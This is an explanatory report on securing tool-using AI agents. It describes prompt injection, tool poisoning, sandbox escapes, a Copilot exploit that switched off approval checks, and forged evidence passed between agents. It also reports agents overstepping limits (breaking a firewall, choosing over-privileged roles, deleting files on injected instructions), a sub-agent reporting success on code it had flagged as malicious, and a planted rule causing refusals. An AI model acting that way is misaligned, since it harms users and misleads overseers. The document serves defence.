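| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | Not stated | 2.3% | iAfrica |

Both companies have since released newer models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers Anthropic's November release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

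Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of Gray Swan's attacks, though both cover 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded against an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 27.0% of cases in OpenAI's test and 20.0% in Anthropic's. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's test, and Opus 5's was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's. That suggests Opus 5 is more resistant, but differences in safeguards could account for some of the gap.

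Astra's 0.21% attack success rate against GPT-Red is weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI used the same kind of attacker to train the model. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time, but Gray Swan's attacks succeeded in 8.5% of cases, so they probably include techniques that GPT-Red's don't cover. The rate against GPT-Red also varies within a model family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives a figure for GPT-6 Sol that implies about 14 times as many successful attacks as against Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that none of these percentages is the probability of a breach in real use.

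The number of attempts and the type of agent can matter more than the model. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on an agent that controlled a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

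A developer's own tests also change over time. Anthropic reported that its internal attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 in a browser 8.0% of the time without safeguards, while the table gives a rate of 31.5% for the later Opus 4.8. The attacks probably became harder to resist, rather than the models becoming less resistant, because the rate on the newer test fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

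Comparisons within one test are more useful. In Gray Swan's tracker, Anthropic's models were close behind Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3%, while the figure for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same test. Gaps that large should affect which model a company chooses to read its suppliers' invoices.

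## Connecting and calling tools

Tool descriptions appear near the top of the accounts-payable agent's prompt, usually under the system label, and outsiders write many of them. The payment tool might come from the bank, the document search from a software company, and the PDF converter from a volunteer. Each tool adds its maker's text to the context and runs its maker's code, and an attacker can use either.

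### From description to result

Many agents connect to tools through MCP. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and a client inside the agent's software connects to it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the protocol's development kits at more than 400 million a month. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, sets out the messages. A payment would go through five steps:

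1. The client requests the server's list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and the type of each.
2. The client puts these into the context, so the model has a tool that takes a payee, an account number and an amount.
3. The model outputs the tool's name and a value for each argument.
4. The client sends the name and arguments to the server, and the server's code makes the payment.
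5. The server returns a result, which the client adds to the context for the model's next step.

The model never receives the tool's code. It chooses a tool by the description alone, and the description may be wrong or dishonest.

Plugins and skills are other ways to package tools. A plugin adds one or more tools to a particular agent or framework. *VeriGrey* (2026) describes the OpenClaw agent's skill format, which combines a script with a document that explains in ordinary language how to use the script. The document reaches the model much as a tool description does.

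### Instructions in a description

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. The researchers built a tool that added two numbers but also took an unnecessary third argument. Its description included an instruction to fill that argument with the contents of private files. They connected the tool to Cursor, a coding agent, and asked for a sum. Cursor read a file that can hold credentials for other servers, along with the user's private login key, and sent both to the tool. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window did not show the full arguments, so the user could not see the key.

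In a second test, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious server with the adding tool. According to the adding tool's description, all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. Cursor then sent every email there, even when the user had named a different recipient. Cursor did not need to call the malicious tool for this to happen, because the descriptions of both tools were in its context. A poisoned currency converter could likewise cause the accounts-payable agent to misdirect payments it makes with the bank's own tool.

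Invariant Labs sold security tools for agents, and its two demonstrations from April 2025 cannot show how often such attacks succeed. The AgentDojo results of Sakib and colleagues are better evidence of the success rate, which varied greatly between models.

A company can read or scan a server's tool descriptions before connecting it. Scanning them is harder than scanning invoices, because a legitimate description also consists largely of instructions to the model. The server can also label a tool as read-only or destructive, but Model Context Protocol (2026) treats these labels as hints that clients must distrust unless they trust the server. If a client skipped approval for every tool labelled read-only, a malicious server could avoid approval by labelling its own tools that way.

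### A description that changes after approval

Invariant Labs also described, but did not test, a "rug pull", in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. The protocol allows a server to change its list of tools at any time. A server that has declared that it announces changes should notify subscribed clients, which then fetch the new list. Unless the client compares the new descriptions with the old ones, a changed description can enter the context without anyone having read it.

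Pinning prevents this. The client stores a hash of the approved description and refuses the tool if the hash no longer matches. The hash should also cover the schema, since argument names and descriptions reach the model too. But every legitimate update then needs a new approval. If the publisher signs each version with a private key, the client can accept updates from that publisher automatically, but the signature only shows which key signed the text. A dishonest publisher, or anyone who steals the key, can sign a malicious description.

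Neither method covers the code on a remote server. The owner of a document-search tool could start keeping copies of the company's contracts without changing the tool's description, and the hash would still match.

### Arguments that carry commands

The model chooses the tool's arguments after reading the invoice, so a supplier can influence them. Dehghantanha therefore recommends treating the model as an untrusted code generator, and cites a study that found, in 11 agent frameworks, 19 flaws that could let an attacker run code.

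Microsoft (2026) published two flaws of this kind in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. It demonstrated one of them, CVE-2026-26030, with an agent that searched for hotels. The framework inserted the city name from the model into a line of Python, then ran that line to filter the hotels. An attacker could add code to the line by putting a closing quotation mark in the city name, and a single prompt was enough to launch a program on the computer running the agent.

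The framework's developers had blocked a list of risky names, but the researchers reached the same functions through names not on the list. The repaired filter, in version 1.39.4 of the Python package, mainly uses allowlists. It accepts a few safe kinds of expression, such as comparisons, and a few safe functions, and rejects nearly everything else. Like SQL injection, the flaw can be fixed completely, because a program can compare the city with each hotel's record without running it as code.

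CVE-2026-25592 was a vulnerability in Semantic Kernel that let attackers bypass a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Semantic Kernel could run the model's Python in a cloud sandbox with its own files, and a helper function outside the sandbox copied files from it to the user's computer. The developers had accidentally made that function available to the model as a tool, and the function accepted any destination. Injected text could make the agent write a malicious program inside the sandbox and copy it into the folder of programs that Windows starts at sign-in.

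The CVE Program's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. In the same record, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation in February 2026. In version 1.71.0, Microsoft removed the file-writing function from the model's tools and restricted the folders the function can write to when a developer's code calls it.

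The schema would not have stopped either attack. It can require the city and the destination to be text, but both malicious values were text. Useful checks are narrower, requiring the city to match an entry in a list, the destination to lie inside one folder after the software resolves any shortcuts in the path, and an amount to fall within a set range.

Identifiers also need to be checked. A payment server might return a number for a draft batch of payments, and the model passes that number back in its next call. Model Context Protocol advises servers to verify on every call that the caller may use such an identifier. Without that check, an injected instruction could supply another customer's batch number. A thief's bank account can be valid, so checking an argument's form is not enough, and the payment also has to pass action authorisation.

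A sandbox limits the damage from code that gets past these checks if it blocks access to private files and the network. It does not restrict tools that run outside it, and the Semantic Kernel attack escaped through such a tool. It also cannot contain a payment, because the bank tool is useful only if it changes something outside the sandbox.

### Results that contain instructions

An honest tool can return a hostile result, as the email tool does when it delivers the invoice with hidden lines.

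Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a report by one of the researchers who found CVE-2025-53773, shows how one such instruction can remove an agent's approval checks. Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, could edit a project's files without the user's approval. Text planted in a source file made it add a line to the project's settings that automatically approved all its later actions, then run a command of the attacker's choice. The researcher used a source file because it was easiest to test, and expected a web page or a tool's result to work equally well.

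Microsoft received the report on 29 June 2025 and fixed the flaw that August. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) includes an assessment from the same month that lists no known exploitation.

The edit that switched off approvals was a well-formed call to a file tool, in a folder where Copilot was supposed to work. A check on arguments would have caught it only if a rule specifically protected the settings files. Embrace The Red adds that developers often run several agents in one project folder, so one agent could rewrite another's settings.

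Scanning tool results before they enter the context has the weaknesses already described for incoming files, and the result format adds others. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) result can contain audio, which a text scanner cannot check. It can also link to files, and a scanner that reads only the result will not check them. Under the protocol, clients should also pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its call. A malicious server could put an injection in those messages, so the scanner has to read them too.

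An output schema helps with structured results, because a field declared as a whole number cannot hold a sentence. But for compatibility with older clients, a server should also send the same data as plain text. If the client validates the structured copy but gives the model the text copy, a server can bypass the check by putting different content in each.

### Poisoned packages and skills

An attacker who can change the code of a tool, or of the agent itself, does not need to influence the model. On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a model gateway, to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that LiteLLM has over 95 million downloads a month.

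According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 searched a computer for login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. The maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in their own build process. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

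Some victims may never have chosen to install LiteLLM, because other packages, including agent frameworks and MCP servers, can install it automatically. Customers who ran the official container image were safe because it installs exact, pinned versions of its components, so it did not pick up the new release. Pinning also delays legitimate security fixes, and it doesn't protect a company that pins a version that was malicious from the start. LiteLLM has signed its container images since version 1.83.0. A signature lets users detect an image that someone else built, but not a flaw or malicious change introduced before signing.

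Skills spread with less scrutiny than most packages. Anyone can upload one to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public directory. *VeriGrey* reports that the second most downloaded skill there lets an agent find and add more skills by itself. *Context Matters* (2026) cites a report by the security company Trend Micro on malicious skills that distributed Atomic, a program that steals data from Macs.

*After the Party* (2026) followed OpenClaw's skill registry from March to July 2026, while the number of skills nearly doubled. Tens of thousands contained signs that they ran system commands and used the network, which many legitimate skills also do. The security scanners' detection rates ranged from about 22% to 61% when measured against a reference audit, and a majority vote among the scanners could not reliably replace the audit. A company is safer with a short list of skills that someone has read, as long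 as the agent can't add to the list.

### What researchers found in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that became popular in early 2026. Users send it requests through messaging apps, and it can run commands on their computers. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines five stages of its operation: loading its settings and skills, taking in content, reasoning with its memory, choosing actions, and carrying them out.

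Researchers demonstrated an attack or failure at each stage. A poisoned skill silently replaced a legitimate one and returned the attacker's output. A web page overrode the user's request. A false rule planted in memory made the agent refuse harmless requests in later sessions. Commands that looked harmless individually combined to exhaust the computer's resources. When choosing actions, the agent failed without any attacker. Asked for a basic security inspection, it changed the firewall and restarted services until the system became inaccessible.

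Deng and colleagues conclude that a defence at one stage can't make up for a failure at another. Filtering web pages does little if the agent has already loaded a malicious skill, and a sandbox does not remove a false rule from memory. They also point out that users can switch off OpenClaw's sandbox and its signature checks on plugins. Their case studies show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they work. They propose a design with five layers of defence but do not measure how much protection it would give.

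*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 attacks on QClaw, one of the variants, succeeded (55.1%), including 12 of 14 attempts to obtain credentials. The overall rate depends on the mix of attacks, and it may not hold for OpenClaw itself.

Users often report more ordinary problems. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) analysed 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security and matched them to a standard list of software weaknesses. Familiar flaws became more serious when they combined with the agent's memory, plugins, credentials and freedom to act. The study also grouped 543 suggestions from users and developers into seven strategies. According to the paper, none is sufficient alone.

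### Gateways for tool traffic

A gateway between the client and its MCP servers, like the one from Obsidian Security, lets a company apply many of these checks in one place. The gateway can remove tools that aren't on the company's allowlist from tool lists, compare tool descriptions with the pinned versions, and scan results. It can also check the arguments of outgoing calls and block the calls.

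The allowlist has to identify the server as well as the tool, because two servers can each offer a tool called "search". Model Context Protocol recommends adding a server identifier to each tool's name. The company should assign this identifier, because the protocol warns against using the name that a server gives itself, which may not be unique.

The July 2026 specification also lets a server mark arguments for the client to copy into the header of its web request, so a gateway can act on those values without parsing the whole message. But a gateway that checks payments has to read the full call, because the server's developer decides which arguments to mark. The rules also exclude the schema's type for decimal numbers, so an amount could appear only as text or as a whole number of cents. Developers are also told to keep personal data and secrets out of headers, because other equipment on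 the network can read them.

Some tool traffic never reaches a network gateway. An MCP server on the employee's machine can exchange messages directly with the client, and a coding agent's built-in file editor, which Copilot used to change its settings, may not use MCP. The gateway also has no record of what a server does with a contract after receiving it. The malicious LiteLLM versions sent stolen passwords straight to the attacker without making a tool call, so stopping this would have required a control on the computer's outgoing connections.

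## Delegating work to sub-agents

When a sub-agent checks invoices for the accounts-payable agent, its report enters the main agent's context much as a tool result does. A supplier can influence that report through the invoice's wording. Delegating the check can keep the supplier's text away from the agent that makes payments, but it can also keep signs of forgery from reaching that agent.

### How a supervising agent divides a task

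Orchestration means splitting a task among several agents and combining their results. The supervising agent, or orchestrator, writes a brief for each sub-agent, gives it context and tools, and receives a report. Each sub-agent works in its own context, so the orchestrator usually reads the report without seeing the documents behind it. For example, a sub-agent checking an invoice might receive the invoice, the contract and a request to confirm that they agree, and return a two-sentence report.

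Some systems have no orchestrator, and their agents exchange messages directly. *AgenticCyOps* (Mitra, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a central orchestrator gives a company one place to anchor trust but is a single point of failure, while direct messages let a compromised agent reach the others. Six agents that all talk to each other have 15 links between them, compared with five if one is an orchestrator and the others talk only to it.

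Permissions matter as much as messages. If the invoice sub-agent inherits the bank tool, hidden lines in an invoice could trigger a payment before the main agent reads any report. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) records a run in which one sub-agent fetched a web page of programming advice and another checked its work. The page contained an instruction to delete a file, and both sub-agents followed it because both could run commands. The orchestrator accepted both reports, and its final answer did not mention the deletion. One run doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a second agent is a poor check if it reads the same hostile page with the same permissions.

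### False error messages

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025), an early study of attacks between agents, describes attacks that exploit how orchestrators respond to errors. It distinguishes the content that agents pass on from metadata, such as status reports and error messages, which the orchestrator uses to choose the next step. In the simplest attack, a user asks for the contents of a file. The file contains a fake error message saying that the file must be run as a program before anyone can read it. The file-reading sub-agent reports the error, and the orchestrator tells a code-running sub-agent to run the file.

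The researchers tested three agent frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generation. A malicious web page led the systems to run the attacker's code in 45% to 64% of attempts on average, depending on the orchestrator. Older injection templates almost never worked. GPT-4o never ran such code when the user asked for it directly. In several runs, the coding sub-agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but then reported success. The orchestrator then told it to run the code.

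Triedman and colleagues call this laundering, because the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as a trusted sub-agent's report. Those models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

### What a summary leaves out

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested much newer models in unmodified copies of Claude Code and Codex. They wrote 180 questions about fictional events and stored the answers in files, then added forged records that contradicted the genuine ones. Each forgery had two flaws a careful reader could notice: it was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

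The orchestrator either searched the files itself or had to delegate the search to a sub-agent. In Claude Code the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker sub-agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex they were GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra. The table shows how many times out of 180 questions each arrangement returned the forged answer.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads | Weaker model alone | Weaker sub-agent reads | Equally strong sub-agent reads |
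|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, note signed by a senior archivist | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, note signed by a senior archivist | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |

Delegating to an equally strong model added almost no errors, so the weaker reader caused most of the harm. The paper's title still overstates the result. With five forged documents, Claude Code made far fewer errors than Haiku alone, so the orchestrator caught some of Haiku's errors. Delegation also made little difference where the orchestrator already accepted the forgery, as Codex did with the correction notice.

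In Claude Code's records, Opus 5 pointed out the missing provenance every time it read the five forged documents itself, but Haiku's summaries mentioned it in only 96 of 180 runs. The orchestrator gave the forged answer in 54 of the 84 runs without that warning (64%) and in 21 of the 96 with it (22%). The missing warning is probably only part of the explanation. In the test with the archivist's note, most summaries also omitted the warning, but the error rates with and without it were too close to tell apart. The orchestrator also took about half as many steps when it delegated, which may mean it checked less.

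How a report arrives also affects whether an orchestrator accepts it. In another test, orchestrators accepted the same false report in 85% of cases when it came as a sub-agent's tool result and in 46% when it came as a message from a peer.

Simple precautions helped. On 40 questions, the forged answer got through 15 times with no precaution. It got through three times when a verifier required the sub-agent to quote the original record, and once when the verifier was told only that the files might be unreliable. It never got through when the orchestrator had to read the record itself. But these precautions depend on the forgery having visible flaws. When Wang and Mannby removed both flaws from the correction notice, Opus 5 accepted it 175 times out of 180 without any delegation.

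That result is a problem for the accounts-payable agent, because a false notice of new bank details may contain no visible flaw. The sub-agent could report that the invoice matches the contract and that the supplier has a new account. The main agent would then receive the account number as an internal finding, with no sign that it came from the supplier's email. Both products resisted explicit instructions hidden in the files wherever the researchers tested for this, so a plausible false fact may now be more dangerous than a hidden instruction.

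### Keeping the source attached

Information can also change as it passes between agents, even without an attack. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed unsupported claims through five agents in a row, each of which wrote a summary for the next. When all five agents ran the same small open model, 63% of the final versions kept the original meaning, compared with only 31% when each agent ran a different model.

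The researchers then gave the agents a structured record with separate fields for the claim, its source, its evidence and whether the evidence supported it. In the same-model pipelines, 97% of the claims now kept their meaning. But 6% to 16% of the outputs at each stage failed to reproduce the record correctly. Ordinary software can copy a source field from one message to the next without error, so the company shouldn't use the model for that.

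*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, recommends tracking which agent introduced a claim, which agents checked or reused it, and which message carried it. That record would link the false account number back to the invoice even if three agents had repeated it.

### An executor that checks for itself

A record of sources helps only if something acts on it. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested a system in which the component that carries out actions does not rely on the other agents' approval. It has four roles:

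1. The Supervisor passes each task through the other roles in a fixed order. It is ordinary code and uses no language model.
2. The Researcher retrieves documents and summarises them.
3. The Validator reads the summary and approves or rejects the task.
4. The Executor carries out approved tasks on a database built from 1,000 real email headers.

Before it acts, the Executor requires a token that the Validator has signed with a secret key. The token covers one task and the resources that task may use, and it works only once, so an attacker can't reuse an old approval. The Executor also asks a policy engine, separate software that applies written rules, whether the action is allowed. For an action *a* on resources *r*, the rule amounts to

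$$\text{execute}(a,r)=V(a,r)\times P(a,r)$$

where *V* is 1 if the token is valid and *P* is 1 if the policy allows the action. Either one can stop the action by being 0.

The researchers ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, three times under each of two attacks. In the attack they call memory poisoning, they replaced the Validator with a routine that forges approvals. In agent hijacking, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a fake approval, and the Validator read the resulting summary.

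| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks the Validator stage approved | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

The 0% rate under memory poisoning shows that the Executor enforced the policy it was given, even with a compromised Validator. It doesn't show that any part of the system recognised an unsafe action, because the policy in the main test copied the labels that the researchers later used to score the results. The policy refused any task labelled "unsafe". If someone had labelled a destructive task "safe" by mistake, the Executor would have carried it out and the scoring would have counted that as correct.

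Safin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions and resources that did not use the labels, and no unsafe task got through. But the same group had written both the tasks and the list, and the list matched the labels on all 60 tasks.

The researchers also tested each check alone, in a single run, against an attacker who had stolen the signing key. The policy alone stopped every unsafe task, but the token alone stopped none because the attacker could make *V* equal 1 for any action. So a company that uses signed tokens still needs a policy that defines which actions are permitted. Tokens should help against attackers without the key, but the researchers did not test this.

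Agent hijacking never led to an unsafe action, even with the checks off, so these attacks provide little evidence about whether the checks help. The Validator treated the fake approval as suspicious and rejected about half of the safe tasks along with the unsafe ones. An extra model call that removed claims of prior approval from the summary cut the share of safe tasks blocked from 49.1% to 7.4%. The Validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the Executor stopped them. The fake approvals were conspicuous, and subtler ones might be harder to remove.

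In accounts payable, a policy like the handwritten one would let the agent edit the supplier's record but would not check the new account number. To stop the fraud, the token and the policy would also have to cover the number and its source.

### Isolating what the tools return

Sub-agents can also shield the main agent from untrusted text. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the main agent never reads a tool's raw output. Before each tool call, the main agent declares the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address, and their types. A temporary worker agent then reads the output and fills in those fields. The worker doesn't receive the user's request or the main agent's history, and its context disappears when it finishes. This resembles the two-model designs in which a model without tools reads untrusted text.

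The barrier addresses the problem that hostile text stays in an ordinary agent's context. In AgentDojo tasks that took four tool calls, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injection arrived in the first tool result and 5.9% of the time when it arrived in the third.

If a worker tries to call a further tool that could change something, such as one that sends email, another model compares the call with the user's request. That model receives the list of calls but none of the tools' output, which an attacker might have written. If the model rejects the call, AgentSys removes instruction-like text from the tool's output and lets the worker try again.

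The main results come from AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

| Set-up | Attack success | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.66% | 63.54% | 48.27% |
| Isolated workers only | 2.19% | 56.10% | 52.61% |
| Full AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% | 52.87% |

Isolation provides most of the protection, and the other parts recover the lost utility. On a second test suite, ASB, attacks on the full system succeeded 4.25% of the time. On AgentDojo, the full system used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

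Attackers who knew the design succeeded somewhat more often. An automated attacker that revised its text after each failure succeeded in 2.06% of all cases and 6.94% of those in the banking tasks. A handwritten attack that told the worker to add an extra field succeeded in 1.43%. Wen and colleagues call the replies "schema-validated", but the check they describe only confirms that a reply is a well-formed data object. A stricter check could reject undeclared fields, but a declared text field could still carry an instruction.

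Restricting the reply can also remove useful evidence. A worker that returns only a supplier's name and account number doesn't report the odd date or missing reference that let Opus 5 spot the forgeries.

### When dividing the work reduces risk

The framework that connects the agents also affects how often they fail under attack. *Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in eight agent designs against 14 types of attack. Breaks included using a forbidden tool, exceeding a budget and adopting an attacker's goal. The average break rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT. Designs with more tools, more retries or weaker separation between planning, memory and tools tended to do worse.

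Attacks on delegation caused breaks in 18% of runs under standard settings and 46% under more permissive ones, which suggests that a company can reduce this risk by tightening its settings. The exact rates may be unreliable because the paper contradicts itself. It reports that each of the eight designs failed against direct prompt injection in at least 30% of runs, but gives an average below 20% for the same attack.

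*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 attack routes on a six-agent system. Four changes to the system's architecture reduced the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, so the channels that delegation adds can be made less exposed than they are by default.

Delegating work to sub-agents is safest when the sub-agent that reads outside text can't take harmful actions and can return only a few restricted values. Delegation adds risk when a weaker model reads the evidence for an important decision and sends back free text, or when several agents share permissions and accept one another's reports.

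The invoice sub-agent should therefore have no access to the bank tool, email or supplier records. It can return the invoice number, the amount, the account number and whether the charges match the contract. The account number should keep the invoice's label, so that it can't replace the one in the supplier's record. That rule doesn't cover inflated charges, so the company should use a strong model to check the invoice against the contract.

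## Authorising actions

When the main agent proposes a payment, the surrounding software must allow or block it. An ordinary permission check tests only whether the agent's login may pay suppliers. The accounts-payable agent's login has that permission because the agent's job is to pay suppliers, so the check passes whether the payment began with the clerk's request or with white text hidden in an invoice.

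### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the same failure in a much simpler program. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, had a compiler that recorded statistics about its own use. The compiler had permission to write to any file in its home directory so that it could save these statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in that directory. The user did not have permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

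The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the user, but it could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry permission to use it. With capabilities, the user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the user had none for the billing file.

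The accounts-payable agent combines the company's rights with the supplier's words in a similar way. A programmer can rewrite a compiler to keep its authorities apart, but a language model can't reliably separate them, which is why David C considers it inherently confusable. The software around the model can apply Hardy's idea instead. For each invoice, it could give the agent a token that authorises payment of only that invoice, and only to the account on record, similar to the single-use tokens in Safin and colleagues' system. The agent then couldn't pay any other account, whatever the model output.

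### What the agent may do and what the task requires

An agent's permissions usually cover everything it might need for any of its tasks, but a single task needs only a few of them. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its current job requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there.

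Agents don't reliably choose the option with less privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control.

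*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates least privilege into five levels. The right-hand column applies them to the accounts-payable agent.

| Level | A limit for the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|
| Which tools the agent has | Email, contract search and payments, but no general web access |
| Whether this step needs the tool | No payment until the sub-agent has checked the invoice |
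| Which arguments the call may contain | Only the payee and account in the supplier's record |
| How much data comes back | The last four digits of an account number instead of all of them |
| What a sub-agent inherits | The invoice and contract, without the bank tool |

The company also has to choose whether the agent acts with the clerk's rights or has an identity and rights of its own. With the clerk's rights, it can't do anything the clerk couldn't, but it may inherit access that has nothing to do with invoices, and the logs may not show which of the two acted. With a separate identity, the logs can show who acted, and the company can cut off the agent without locking out the clerk. But if one agent serves several departments, it may need more rights than any one of its users has. That would put it in the position of Tymshare's compiler, so the software should also check the rights of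 the person who made the request.

Narrow, short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. If the agent's bank credential works for ten minutes and only for today's batch of payments, a thief who copies it using malware, such as the malicious LiteLLM versions, has little time to use it. But an agent hijacked by prompt injection already has the credential and can misuse it within those ten minutes.

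### A policy for invoices

A policy engine applies the company's rules outside the model. The agent can propose calls, but it can't edit the rules. A short policy for two of the agent's tools might look like this:

```
pay(supplier, account, amount, invoice)
  1  DENY   if the supplier is not on the approved list
  2  DENY   if the account differs from the supplier's record
  3  DENY   if the amount differs from the invoice total
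  4  ASK    if the recorded account changed in the last 30 days
  5  ASK    if the amount is over £5,000
  6  ALLOW  otherwise

change_account(supplier, new_account)
  7  ASK    always
```

The engine checks the rules for that tool in order and applies the first one that matches. Suppose a £3,200 invoice contains hidden lines that give a new bank account and fully succeed in redirecting the model. If the model proposes a payment to the new account, rule 2 blocks it. If the model first tries to change the supplier's record, rule 7 sends the change to an employee. The persuasiveness of the hidden lines doesn't affect either decision, because the engine doesn't read them.

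Now suppose the contract price is £4,000 and the supplier bills £4,900. The supplier is on the approved list, the account is correct and the amount is below the limit. Rule 3 only compares the payment with a total that the supplier wrote, so the engine allows the payment and the company loses £900. A rule that compared the total with the contract price would catch this, provided the price came from a record the supplier couldn't influence.

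*Agenra* (2026), a policy language for agents, acknowledges the same limit. Its core has mathematical proofs about how it checks calls, but the language can't enforce a requirement that nobody wrote into the policy. It also relies on the application to specify which sources are trustworthy, and a trusted search tool can still return text that an attacker wrote. If the invoice policy got its contract price from the document store, a forged contract could defeat the new rule.

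A policy that checks each call separately has another gap. A supplier could avoid rule 5 by splitting a £9,000 bill into two £4,500 invoices, because each payment would match its own invoice. *Agenra* tracks earlier calls and can enforce a quota, such as a daily total. An attempt counts towards the quota even if the tool then fails, because the bank may have made the payment before the connection broke.

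### Policies written for each task

A fixed policy has to suit every task the agent performs, so it often permits more than the current one needs. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a language model to write a policy for each request and ordinary code to enforce it. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. The system works in five steps:

1. Before the agent reads any outside content, a model receives the user's request and the list of tools and writes the first policy.
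2. Code checks every call that the agent proposes. Forbid rules take precedence over allow rules, and a call that matches no rule fails. The agent receives an error message and can try another way.
3. After a call runs, a model decides whether the policy may need to change. It sees the request and the call but not the result, so text in that result can't influence this decision.
4. If a change may be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
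5. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, looks for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not.

If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the old policy *P* allows, the new policy *P′* takes effect immediately only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any other change is an expansion of the agent's permissions and needs approval, either from a person or through a setting. Reductions can happen automatically.

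In the paper's running example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading other messages and posting a summary on Slack, so the policy has to expand. One of those messages contains an injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would require another expansion. Both requests for more access begin with text in an email. The solver can identify both as expansions, but the approver has to recognise which one is legitimate.

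With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved utility. It reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, which was also used to test AgentSys. Most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of the legitimate ones.

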